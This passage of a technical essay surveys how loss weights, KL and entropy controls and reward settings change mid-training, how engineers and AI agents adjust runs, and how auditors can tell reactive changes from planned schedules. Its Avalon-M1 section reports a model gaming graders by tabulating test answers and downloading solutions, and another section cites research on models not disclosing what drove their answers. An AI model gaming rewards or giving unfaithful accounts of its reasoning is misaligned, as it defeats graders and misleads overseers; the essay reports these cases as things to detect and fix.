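Kojic and colleagues trace the drop to how their software, Megatron-LM, computes the term. The processors can't hold the whole batch at once, so they work through it in rounds. The software keeps a running average of how many tokens each expert has received and uses it to compute the loss in each round. Each processor handles two sequences at a time, so a batch of 4,096 sequences takes 8 rounds on 256 processors and 16 on 128. More rounds give the average more time to settle before the software resets it.

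An example shows why this lowers the loss. Suppose one processor receives code and prose in alternate rounds. The router sends all code to expert 1 and all prose to expert 2, and gives the chosen expert a probability of 0.8 each time. Over the batch, the loads are equal. In the first round, the average contains only code, so the loss is 2 · (1 · 0.8 + 0 · 0.2) = 1.6. The next three rounds give 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The mean loss is 1.3 over two rounds and 1.2 over four, although the router is the same.

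This explanation depends on which tokens the software counts. If it adds up the counts from the whole cluster, each round also covers half as many sequences after the move, which works in the opposite direction. Kojic and colleagues don't describe a test that would settle this, such as running the same checkpoint on both clusters, but they say the shift had no material effect on training quality.

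An outsider who saw only the curve might conclude that the developers had changed the balancing weight or that the router had suddenly improved. To rule out these explanations, an auditor would need to know the number of processors and how they divided the batch, which most people would not think of as loss settings.

### Balancing experts with a bias

DeepSeek does most of its balancing without a loss term. The program gives each expert i a bias bᵢ and sends a token to the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the router's score for that token. After each step, it adjusts every bias by a fixed amount u:

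bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, and n̄ is the average over all experts. The sign is +1 for an underloaded expert and −1 for an overloaded one. The bias affects which experts the program picks, but the score alone determines how much each chosen expert contributes to the output. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that, unlike a balancing loss, this approach doesn't interfere with the training gradients.

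In DeepSeek-V4, u is 0.001. Suppose a token's score plus bias is 0.52 for an overloaded expert and 0.50 for an underloaded one. At every step the first sum falls by 0.001 and the second rises by 0.001, so the gap shrinks by 0.002. After ten steps both are 0.51, and after one more the token goes to the underloaded expert. This assumes that the scores stay the same and that neither expert's load crosses the average.

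The rule balances loads over a whole batch, so most of the tokens in a single sequence could still go to a few experts. DeepSeek therefore keeps a balancing loss within each sequence, with a small weight of 0.0001.

This is rule-based feedback on a very large scale. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 40 layers with a learned router and 256 experts in each, which makes 10,240 biases. At the largest batch size, its 32 trillion tokens would take about 424,000 steps, so the program adjusted biases more than four billion times. A list of these changes would be too long for anyone to read, but an auditor with the rule and the token counts could recompute any of them. Two checkpoints are enough for a rough check. For example, no bias can move by more than 0.25 between checkpoints 250 steps apart.

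### Trinity Large's smoother rule

The fixed step has a drawback, because an expert that is 1% above the average load gets the same push as one with twice the average. The biases therefore keep jumping back and forth around their ideal values. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this made their model unstable, and replaced the rule for Trinity Large:

vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄

stepᵢ = 0.0005 · tanh(2vᵢ)

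The function tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at −1 and 1. An expert with twice the average load gets a step of −0.00048, and one with a load 1% above average gets −0.00001. The program then subtracts the average step over all experts from each expert's step and averages the result with its previous adjustment, which reduces noise.

In early tests, steps proportional to the imbalance, with no upper limit, evened out the loads quickly but led to instability later. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), which describes a model for brain scans, reports that the original rule didn't keep the model's experts well balanced either. The model's developers chose proportional steps and limited the bias itself.

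It is unclear how much the new rule helped Trinity Large. In the first few runs, the loads drifted apart until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and two other fixes only delayed this. Short of time, the team then made six changes at once, including the new rule, a balancing loss within each sequence, and three more layers without experts. The loads stayed balanced after these changes, but the team had no time to test them separately.

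One of the six changes was to z-loss. Its planned weight was 0.0001, but a bug made the program use 0. The team noticed that the largest logits kept growing and turned the term on in the middle of the run. By then, larger weights destabilised the network, so the team settled on 0.000001, a hundredth of the planned weight. This discretionary change stopped the growth. An auditor who read the intended settings would have believed that z-loss was active from the start. A log of each term's actual contribution to the total would have shown that z-loss added nothing until the team turned it on.

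### Weighting the loss by data source

Loss weights can also apply to sources of data. Raising the sampling share of mathematics makes the model read more of it, whereas raising the loss weight makes the same mathematical text count for more. *Beyond Data Schedule*, from October 2026, introduces a rule called LARE that sets these weights during the run. It keeps a running average ℓᵢ of the loss on each source and computes

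wᵢ = (1/√ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ · (1/√ℓⱼ)

where πⱼ is source j's share of the tokens that count towards the loss. The division keeps the average weight at 1. All weights stay at 1 during the learning-rate warmup, and afterwards the program recomputes them at every step.

Suppose general text makes up 90% of these tokens, with a loss of 2.9, and mathematics makes up 10%, with a loss of 0.5. The weights are then 0.88 for general text and 2.11 for mathematics. LARE therefore favours the source with the lower loss, while the online mixing method of Albalak and colleagues does the opposite. LARE's developers argue from a simplified model that the noise in a source's gradient grows with the square root of its loss, so dividing by that root equalises the noise across sources.

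Total losses from before and after the end of the warmup are not comparable, even though the weights average 1. In the example, the total falls from 2.66 to 2.39 when the rule takes effect.

The main experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on general text, mathematics and code, in the proportions 7 : 0.5 : 0.5. After 240 billion tokens, LARE scored higher than equal weights on all five tests:

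| | Equal weights | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.7 | 46.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 15.8 | 24.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7 | 24.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 9.8 | 15.4 |

These are large gains for a change that uses no extra data, although each figure comes from a single run. But they don't show that the weights need to respond to the losses. The researchers compared LARE with fixed weights only in shorter runs of 30 billion tokens. The table covers the runs with seven parts general text to one part mathematics, and each cell gives the MMLU score and then the GSM8K score:

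| Optimizer | Equal weights | Mathematics × 4, fixed | LARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 31.3 / 21.9 | 31.8 / 39.2 | 31.4 / 33.7 |
| Muon | 31.4 / 27.7 | 32.1 / 43.3 | 32.2 / 39.8 |
| ActGD (the researchers' own) | 31.8 / 28.6 | 32.2 / 40.2 | 32.0 / 34.5 |

Weighting mathematics four times as heavily as general text beat LARE on both tests with two of the three optimizers. With Muon, it scored 0.2 points lower than LARE on MMLU and 3.5 points higher on GSM8K. In further Muon runs with three parts general text to one part mathematics, it scored 0.6 points lower on MMLU and 1.2 points higher on GSM8K. However, a team can't know the best fixed weight beforehand. The researchers trained four extra models per setting to look for it, and LARE avoids that search. Still, LARE's ratio hardly moved once the method was active. In the Muon run the ratio averaged 2.30 and ended at 2.41, so a scheduled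 jump to about 2.3 would probably have done nearly as well.

LARE also works less well when mathematics is already plentiful. With equal amounts of both sources, it lowered the MMLU score by 0.5 to 0.9 points. In the ActGD run with this mix, mathematics supplied about 43% of the tokens that counted but 68% of the weighted loss.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model that chases the score too hard can end up with odd text that the scorer happens to like. Developers often prevent this by penalising distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage:

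R = r − β · log(π / ρ)

Here r is the score, π is the probability the current model gives its answer, and ρ is the probability the reference model gives the same answer. If the current model is four times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm is 1.39, and a weight of β = 0.1 takes 0.139 off the reward. The average of the logarithm over the current model's answers is the KL divergence, measured in nats.

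In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and let β vary:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

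new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One of the KL targets was 8 nats. If the model's KL divergence is 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, and a β of 0.1 becomes 0.102. No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

A controller this slow can respond too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with an adaptive β in which the model moved far from its starting point. The penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward fell in the middle of training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used an adaptive β, but still had to discard any run that ended more than 20 nats from its starting point. It reports that such models often repeated themselves to exploit the reward.

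More recent teams disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two continuations of a training run on mathematics and code, one with β = 0.001 and one with β = 0. With β = 0.001, the penalty quickly pulled the model back to the reference, and the model's score on a mathematics competition barely improved. The report sets β to 0 for all the released models.

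*ReToolSQL* (2026), which studies a model that writes database queries, instead reports setting β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. Without any penalty, the model's answers lost their variety within about 40 steps and its accuracy levelled off, whereas with the schedule its accuracy kept improving well past that point. The two findings are compatible if the penalty helps early in training and hurts later, but they come from different models and tasks.

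Some newer feedback rules adjust β without aiming for a fixed distance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a model on how another model changed during its own training, and adjusts β according to whether the average reward signal is positive or negative. A log of KL values would not be enough to recompute that β. *REVA-PO* (2026), on writing reports for chest X-rays, uses a separate β for every answer and resets the reference model based on validation results. A reset changes the penalty even if β stays the same, because the program then measures the distance from a different model.

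### Keeping the answers varied

Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. It is 0.69 if the next token is equally likely to be either of two words, and 0.20 if the probabilities are 95% and 5%. When entropy falls to nearly zero, the model writes almost the same answer every time, so training that relies on comparing answers has little to compare. Many developers therefore add an entropy bonus with a weight α.

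A good fixed value of α is hard to find. In one of the Skywork team's early experiments, α = 0.005 kept the answers varied and gave better test results than 0.001. In a later experiment from a different starting model, 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0005 all eventually made the entropy shoot up until the model collapsed. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows that a fixed weight can also fail partway through a run. The entropy was steady at first but began to swing wildly after step 200.

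The Skywork team's solution was a controller with a target entropy of 0.2. It keeps a number c, which starts at 0. After each step, c rises by 0.005 if the entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above. The weight α equals c while the entropy is at or below the target, and 0 otherwise. If the entropy stays at 0.15 for three steps, c reaches 0.015. If the entropy then rises to 0.22, the bonus switches off at once and c drops to 0.010.

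The printed rule doesn't keep c from falling below zero, although the team's definition of the loss requires α to be at least zero. If entropy stayed above the target for the first 100 steps, c would reach −0.5, and when entropy later dropped too low, the bonus would push it down further. The actual program presumably stops c at zero, and checking the code would settle whether it does. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) repeats the update without a floor, so an auditor who worked from either description could compute the wrong weights for an entire run.

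*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* avoids this problem by giving α upper and lower limits. Its rule keeps α constant while the entropy is inside a chosen band and changes it in proportion to the entropy's distance from the band otherwise. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) sets the target to a fraction of the entropy at the start of each run, because starting values differ so much between models. It also gives the bonus only on questions that the model usually gets wrong. To recompute this method's weights, an auditor would need the initial entropy and the model's success rate on every question.

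These controllers also depend on measuring the right model. Large systems often use one copy of the model to write answers and another to learn from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns about runs where the copy that writes answers falls behind the one that learns. Entropy measured from those answers would be that of an older model, so the controller would react late.

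### Changing the rewards

When a reward combines several scores, their weights matter in the same way as loss weights. Suppose a program's reward is the share of tests it passes plus w times a style score. Program A passes 80% of the tests and has a style score of 0.5, while program B passes 60% and has a style score of 1. A gets the higher reward when w = 0.2 (0.9 against 0.8), but B does when w = 0.6 (1.2 against 1.1).

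Many training methods normalize each answer's reward by subtracting the average of its group and dividing by the standard deviation. If A and B are the whole group, their normalized rewards are +1 and −1, however small the difference between their original rewards. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore has no effect on this pair, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 reverses the direction of learning. Doubling the weights of both scores would double the average reward on the chart but leave the normalized rewards the same. An auditor needs the separate scores to tell these cases apart.

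Some methods adjust the results of this calculation instead of the rewards. *STARE* (2026) multiplies the learning signal of selected tokens by factors that can change by 0.01 per step, depending on whether the entropy is above or below a target. *STARE* found that fixed factors were enough in most settings and used them in all its main experiments.

Developers can also change what the model gets rewarded for without changing any reward weights. The Skywork team began training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer and doubled it once performance had levelled off. An answer that hit the limit scored 0, even if it was on the way to a correct solution, and about 40% of the first answers to mathematics problems hit the limit. Under the higher limit, the same reasoning could earn a 1. The reward function stayed the same, so the change would not appear in a log of reward weights.

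## Decisions made by engineers and by AI agents

Automatic controllers can adjust a loss weight or a learning rate, but they can't detect that a grader is marking correct answers wrong. A person or an AI agent has to find such problems and decide what to do. Whoever does this must watch the right measurements and have permission to act on them. The team also needs a way to try a change and a reason to keep or undo it.

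### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is an early and well-documented example. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single run that lasted ten months and included about 180 days of actual training. The engineers tracked the model's skill with a rating based on games against a fixed pool of older agents, and they changed hyperparameters when improvement stalled. They didn't have the resources for separate trials, so they tried new values in the main run, kept some and reverted others.

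They also changed the network itself about every two weeks, a method they called surgery. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx and the engineers want to add three inputs to x. They add three columns of zeros to W, so y stays the same at first, and training then changes the zeros if the new inputs are useful. Zeros didn't work when they doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because the new units would all have stayed identical. They used small random weights instead, making them as large as they could without noticeably lowering the skill rating.

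After each surgery, the learning rate stayed at 0 for several hours while Adam's averages adjusted. The engineers introduced new game actions gradually, from 0% of training games to 100%. If the rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

The published list of model and game changes gives a date, a step count and a number of parameters for each entry. It leaves out surgeries that the team reverted, as well as minor changes such as adjustments to reward weights. For the hyperparameters of the main run, Berner and colleagues give only ranges. They give dates for a second run, called Rerun, which started from scratch with the final network and game version:

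| Setting | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Varied between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | 0.00005, then 0.000005 from day 42 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01, then 0.001 from day 33 |
| Team spirit (how far players share rewards) | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3, then 0.8 from day 13 |
| Reward horizon, in game time | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 seconds, then 360 from day 20 |
| Batch size, in game steps | Varied between 1.0 and 3.1 million | 1.0 million |

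Rerun followed a simplified schedule that the team planned in advance. It used about 20% of the original run's computation and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Most of the earlier changes were therefore unnecessary for reaching that level of skill, but the team needed the first run to learn which ones mattered.

Some of the decisions were also poor. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, the engineers raised and lowered the learning rate so often that they later called this kind of search "designing skyscrapers". They lost both games at the tournament. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition under time pressure is not the best way to set hyperparameters, and that automated systems should do it instead.

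### A person and a language model at the same controls

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested both a person and a language model as the operator of their Interactive Training system. In the human test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on WikiText-2, about two million words from Wikipedia. In the baseline run, the learning rate fell linearly from 0.00001 to zero. In the other run, a human expert watched the losses on a dashboard and lowered the rate when the training loss oscillated. The expert's run reached a lower validation loss. The paper shows the results only as curves and reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the improvement was.

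In the second test, the learning rate started at 0.005, which is 500 times the baseline's starting value of 0.00001. OpenAI's o4-mini could double or halve the rate at every step, and nine halvings would bring it down to about the baseline's value. The model lowered the rate and the run recovered, while a run that stayed at 0.005 converged poorly. But a fixed rate of 0.005 is very easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a plateau rule that divides the rate by ten, which would need only three cuts to get below 0.00001.

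These tests show that the method works, but they are weak evidence about large runs. The researchers had planted an obvious fault, and they could have repeated the whole run with little compute if the model had made it worse. By contrast, when the loss of Marin's 32B model kept spiking, the engineers tried several plausible remedies over thousands of steps before they found one that worked. In addition, the o4-mini agent was given only losses and learning rates, so it couldn't have found a fault in the data or the architecture.

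### Limits on what an agent may change

Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, gave GPT-5.4 more settings to control but restricted how it could change them. Each setting has a fixed range and a maximum change per decision, and a simple program rejects any request that breaks these limits. Training continues while the model generates its answer. In one experiment, the system requested a decision 100 steps before each evaluation and discarded any answer that took more than 500 steps to arrive.

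That experiment trained a small language model on only 2,000 stories, so that it would memorise them. The validation loss ended at 1.97 with a fixed recipe and at 0.90 when GPT-5.4 could intervene. GPT-5.4 made nine changes across three runs, mainly to the learning rate and to settings that discourage memorisation. Rao and Advani acknowledge that stopping the training early would also have helped.

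Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a simulated robot arm with two bad recipes, one too aggressive and one too cautious:

| | Fixed recipe | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive: safe successes | 12% | 76% |
| Cautious: safe successes | 41% | 71% |

A healthy recipe reached 70%. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.4 lowered the main learning rate in the aggressive runs and raised it in the cautious ones, so a rule that only cuts the rate could not have fixed both. But these were also small models with deliberately introduced faults, and each condition had only three runs.

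The agent also needed a record of its earlier decisions and their results. In one aggressive run without that record, it intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 with it. It kept strengthening the same changes before the earlier ones had taken effect, and the success rate was only 66%.

*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who can request a change and who carries it out. People, scripts and AI agents submit requests to one queue, and the training program applies them only at points its developers have chosen. The developers can hide dangerous actions from the agent. If the highest permitted learning rate is 0.0001 and an agent asks for 0.001, the program applies 0.0001. An auditor therefore needs to know both what the agent requested and what the program did.

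In this system, training stops while the language model responds. On a cluster of 1,000 processors, a one-minute wait would waste about 17 processor-hours, so an agent that acted at every step would be impractical. Rao and Advani avoid this pause, but their agent has to use slightly old measurements.

### Agents that vote on changes

A much larger test comes from Meituan, the Chinese company that develops the LongCat models. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, used a team of AI agents to supervise reinforcement learning while it was under way. A change goes through several steps:

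1. Four agents monitor the run. They look at losses and gradients, the model's answers, test scores, and hardware problems. If one of them finds a fault or a plateau, it starts a discussion.
2. Three other agents independently diagnose the problem and propose changes. They criticise each other's proposals and can run cheap checks, such as trying a new grader on stored answers.
3. Each of the three ranks the remaining proposals. With four proposals, the top choice gets 4 points and the last gets 1. The two proposals with the most points go to a final vote.
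4. A coordinating agent approves, postpones or rejects the winner. It applies some changes while the run continues and restarts from a checkpoint for others.
5. The monitoring agents watch what happens, and the coordinator keeps the change or reverts it.

In a run that trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the agents changed nothing for the first 100 steps. They then corrected how the grader read multiple-choice answers, and later raised the weight of the entropy bonus in several small increments. In total they made 131 initial proposals, of which 110 concerned grading or data. They made 20 changes and later withdrew four of them. Three proposals would have altered the learning rule, but the agents adopted none of these.

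Accuracy peaked at 41.6%, compared with 31.3% for a fixed recipe. The agents could see these test scores during training, so the peak may be somewhat inflated, but the model also did better on all nine benchmarks in the final comparison.

It is less clear that the voting was responsible. Tang and colleagues also tried a single general-purpose agent, Codex, which reached 32.1%. Codex had to restart training for every change and spent 122 of its 273 steps repeating earlier parts of the run. AutoRL could make most changes without a restart, so it got more new training from the same number of steps. The choice of language model also mattered. When GLM-5.2 controlled the run instead of GPT-6.1 Sol, AutoRL's peak fell to 32.9%, barely above Codex's result.

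Meituan also used AutoRL for 14.7 days on a coding model that trained on 224 processors. The run failed 11 times, seven times because a calculation produced an invalid number. The agents lowered the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002, tightened the limits on updates and switched some calculations to higher precision. One of the precision changes caused a new crash, so they reversed that change and kept the others. The model's success rate on software tasks rose from 52.3% to 63.2%. The agents dealt with real faults in an expensive run, so this is better evidence that agents can keep training going than the small tests are. But there was no comparable run under human supervision, so it doesn't show whether engineers would have done better.

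OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a more limited use. It states that researchers used Codex to "monitor and debug the training run" for that model, and that Codex tracked patterns during training and proposed fixes. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex could change any settings itself.

### Trying a change on a branch

AutoRL evaluates a change by comparing the run before and after it. This can be misleading, because the model would have kept learning anyway. After the agents raised the entropy bonus at step 129, accuracy rose above its earlier plateau, but the correction to the grader could also have contributed.

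*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses branches to avoid this problem. At a checkpoint, one language model diagnoses what the learning agents are doing badly, and another proposes several changes to the reward. The system then trains a short branch from that checkpoint with each proposed change, and one with no change. A fixed rule compares the branches. If a proposal clearly beats the unchanged branch and its gain looks stable, training continues from the end of the proposal's branch. Otherwise the reward stays the same.

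The language model's proposals are still discretionary, but rule-based feedback determines which ones are accepted. An auditor with the results from all the branches can recompute that decision without knowing why the model suggested the change.

Wu and colleagues tested this on small games in which a few players collect food together. Branches would use far more compute in a large run. If a team tried three changes at each of ten checkpoints, and each branch lasted 1% of the run, the discarded branches would add about 30% to the compute used. Short branches could also favour changes with quick benefits, which is also a weakness of population-based training.

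### Avalon-M1's audit rounds

Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) mainly changed the tasks rather than the training settings when they trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model from the company General Reasoning. They trained it in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grader. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions to see whether the model was earning rewards without doing the work.

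They looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which often meant that one simple answer could earn that score. They also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had built, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. During the run, this led to 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. The fixes changed graders, feedback messages, files and network access, but not the optimizer's settings.

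In one environment, the model had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead used an existing compiler to get the answers to the public test programs and stored them in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The grader already renamed variables to catch such tables, but variable names didn't affect this one. After the team also varied how constants and brackets were written, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

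A fix like this can lower the average reward without making the model worse. Someone who saw only the reward curve and the hyperparameters might mistake the drop for instability. Zarov and colleagues group their fixes by type rather than by date, so readers can't match them to movements in the curve.

When the team closed one shortcut, the model often found another. In a set of programming tasks, the team removed the correct solutions from the code's history. A later audit found that the model had downloaded the code or the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, and the others averaged 0.05. A single audit before training would have missed this, which is a good argument for frequent checks even when they lead to hundreds of changes.

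### Agents that tune settings between runs

Many AI agents that improve training do not change a run while it is in progress. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) describes an agent that prepares data, trains a model, tests it, records what happened and then plans another attempt. The agent had ten hours and one processor for each task. On a benchmark of such tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 26.94 with this system and 23.21 with only a command line.

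Much of the improvement came from keeping good records. On the tasks for one of the four starting models, the system scored 32.6 with its logging and planning tools and 24.1 without them. Without the tools, the agent lost track of which model it was supposed to test and which earlier fixes it could reuse.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch system also makes its changes between runs. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of these changes shortened training time by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model. Such changes are not mid-run changes if a developer puts them into the configuration before the final run starts.

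The boundary is less clear when an agent continues from an earlier model. AutoTrainess records the starting checkpoint for every attempt. If the fifth attempt starts from the weights of the fourth and uses new data, the data changed partway through the final model's training, even though the log lists two separate runs. *LLMZero* (2026) also combines both kinds of control. One agent proposes settings for the next run, while another compares the current run's curves with those of the best run so far and decides whether to stop it early.

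### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An engineer's or AI agent's explanation for a change can be true but incomplete. For example, an engineer might write "lowered the learning rate because progress had stalled" without mentioning that everyone was impatient because of a tournament three days later. The o4-mini agent had to give a reason of up to 100 words before each choice, but the experiment didn't test whether that reason influenced the choice.

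Rao and Advani made their agent's reasons easier to check by having it predict the effect of each change beforehand. A program later compared the predictions with the measurements. In the language-model runs, 5 of 9 predictions were fully correct, 3 were partly correct and 1 was wrong. In the robot runs, 64 of 86 were fully correct, 21 were partly correct and 1 was wrong.

Recording an agent's prediction before it makes a change is useful because nobody can later rewrite the prediction to fit the result, provided the record is secure. But a prediction that the loss will fall is likely to come true in any healthy run. Comparing the run with a branch that lacks the change would show whether the change caused the improvement. Even then, a correct prediction wouldn't show that the agent acted for the reason it gave.

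*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this more directly by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Newer models may be more or less open, and choosing a learning rate is a different task, but the result is a strong reason not to treat an agent's explanation as proof of what caused its decision.

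An auditor could run a similar test on a training agent. If the agent says it halved the learning rate because the validation loss was rising, the auditor could replace the rising losses with flat ones, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and ask for the decision 100 times. If the agent still halves the rate just as often, the rising loss was probably not the reason. Rao and Advani's run without the decision history was a rough version of this test, and it showed that the history affected how often the agent intervened.

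Such a test requires the exact model, prompt and sampling settings that the developers used, so it may be impossible if the provider has since withdrawn the model. It also can't be done with an engineer, who remembers the original decision and how it turned out. For human decisions, an auditor has to rely on notes from the time, messages between colleagues and interviews.

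## Telling feedback-driven changes from scheduled ones

An auditor can't always question the engineer or agent behind a change. Often the auditor has only a log of the settings used at each step, and even a complete and accurate log may not show whether anyone changed the settings in response to the run.

### Why the values alone can't settle it

Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has finished. The learning rate was 0.0003 until step 41,200, then 0.0001 until step 77,850, then 0.00003. Perhaps a plateau rule made both cuts, or an engineer did. But the team could also have written down those three rates and two step numbers before the run began. For any completed run, one can define

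f(t) = the value used at step t

This f is a schedule that reproduces the history exactly, however the values were produced, so no test on the values alone can rule out a schedule.

A scheduled change can also be described as feedback-driven. Suppose the team had planned to cut the learning rate at step 41,200, and the loss fell below 2.315 for the first time just before that step. The rule "cut the rate when the loss first falls below 2.315" would have produced the same cut. Someone can nearly always find a rule that fits afterwards, because they can choose from losses, gradient norms and test scores.

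A schedule gives the same h(t) for every possible sequence of measurements, while a feedback rule gives a different value for at least some sequences. A single run contains only one sequence, so the two can produce the same settings. For example, the online and offline modes that Zhao and colleagues built would have chosen the same mixtures from the same candidates if the large model's adjusted losses had matched the predicted ones.

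A person could not plausibly have listed in advance the billions of expert-bias adjustments made while training DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a run has only a few changes, their pattern is much weaker evidence of whether they were planned. A planned schedule can have irregular values, like the one researchers computed in advance from the multi-power law. Unplanned changes can also fall on round numbers, because engineers reacting to a run like round numbers too, and many programs check their rules at round intervals.

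### The same problem in control theory

Control engineers face a related difficulty when they study a system that is already under automatic control. Let y be the difference between a chemical reactor's temperature and its target, and let u be the adjustment to its heating:

yₜ₊₁ = a · yₜ + b · uₜ + noise

If the controller always sets uₜ = −k · yₜ, then substituting gives

yₜ₊₁ = (a − b·k) · yₜ + noise

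Engineers can learn only the combination a − b·k from records of normal operation. With k = 0.4, a reactor with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and one with a = 1.1 and b = 1 both give 0.7. Engineers can't distinguish the two using these records, even if they know k exactly. With the controller off, though, a deviation would shrink by 10% per step in the first reactor and grow by 10% per step in the second. Engineers usually solve this problem by disturbing the system on purpose, either by adding a known signal to u or by changing k for a while.

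These engineers know that there is a controller and want to learn about the reactor, whereas an auditor wants to know whether there was a controller at all. But the same difficulty and remedy apply to training. If a program cuts the learning rate after every spike, nobody can tell from that run alone whether the spikes would have faded by themselves.

### Altering the measurements

When a program makes the changes, an auditor can feed it altered measurements and check whether its choice of settings changes. COPUS, the batch-size system that Sakip and colleagues built, is easy to test this way. With a gradient noise scale of 100 and equal throughput, it chooses a batch of 32 over one of 16. If the auditor changes the noise scale to 10, a batch of 16 scores 1.69 and one of 32 scores 1.48, so the program leaves the batch at 16. A schedule that doubled the batch at that step would double it at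 either noise scale.

The auditor can often do this test without any training, by running the controller alone on an edited log. In a full rerun, the first changed setting also changes the weights and therefore all later measurements, so only the controller's first response gives a clean comparison.

A lack of response is harder to interpret, since it covers only the alterations that the auditor tried. The monitor in the K2-Horizon run did not respond to any rise in the loss that lasted fewer than ten steps, so an auditor who inserted a five-step spike might have concluded that no rule depended on the loss. Even a response shows only how this version of the program behaves, and the developers may have used another version or switched the rule off.

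Sometimes a developer has already run a version of this experiment unintentionally, by training two models with the same recipe but different random seeds. Their losses differ slightly, so a plateau rule would probably lower the learning rate at different steps in the two runs. If the learning rate dropped at exactly the same step in both, a schedule is the most likely explanation.

### A plan from before the run

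The simplest evidence of a schedule is a copy of it from before the run. Developers can publish the plan itself or a commitment, a dated cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the plan's contents without revealing them. The auditor later compares the plan with the log.

A match between a run and a plan is convincing only if the team committed to just one plan. If a team commits to a separate plan for every combination of ten yes-or-no decisions, it has 1,024 plans and can later reveal whichever one fits. The team therefore has to send its commitments to somebody who counts them or post them on a public list. The plan also has to be specific, because almost any run would match "decay near the end".

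A mismatch shows that a setting changed, but not why. The batch in Marin's 32B run started at 8,192 sequences, dropped to 7,680 at step 18,500 and returned to 8,192 at step 21,010. The team lowered it because they had gone from four groups of processors to three, and 8,192 doesn't divide evenly by three, so the change was neither scheduled nor a response to the model. But it happened during the long early phase with many loss spikes, and an outsider might have guessed that the team was experimenting with the batch size to stabilize the run.

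Some teams have no schedule to commit to. Marin's 8B run began before its developers knew what recipe they would use, so they could only have committed to the settings for the first phase and perhaps a list of who could change them.

### Coincidence in time

If there is no earlier plan, an auditor can ask whether the changes follow trouble too closely to be chance. Consider a run of 100,000 steps with 20 loss spikes and three cuts in the learning rate, each of which came within 200 steps after a spike. If the 200-step windows after the spikes don't overlap, they cover

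20 · 200 / 100,000 = 4%

of the run. A cut that was equally likely to fall anywhere would land in a window with probability 0.04. For three cuts with independent timing, the probability that all of them do so is

0.04³ = 0.000064

or about 1 in 15,600. If at least two of the three had landed in windows, the probability would be about 0.0047, which is still small.

This is the probability of the pattern if the timing was unrelated to the spikes. It isn't the probability that the cuts were scheduled, which also depends on how common schedules and reactions are in such runs. It also depends heavily on the length of the window:

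| Window after each spike | Share of the run covered | Chance that all three cuts fall inside |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 1% | 0.000001 |
| 200 steps | 4% | 0.000064 |
| 1,000 steps | 20% | 0.008 |
| 2,500 steps | 50% | 0.125 |

An auditor who looks at the cuts and then chooses the shortest window that contains them will exaggerate the evidence. The auditor should base the window's length on something else, such as how often the team checked the loss.

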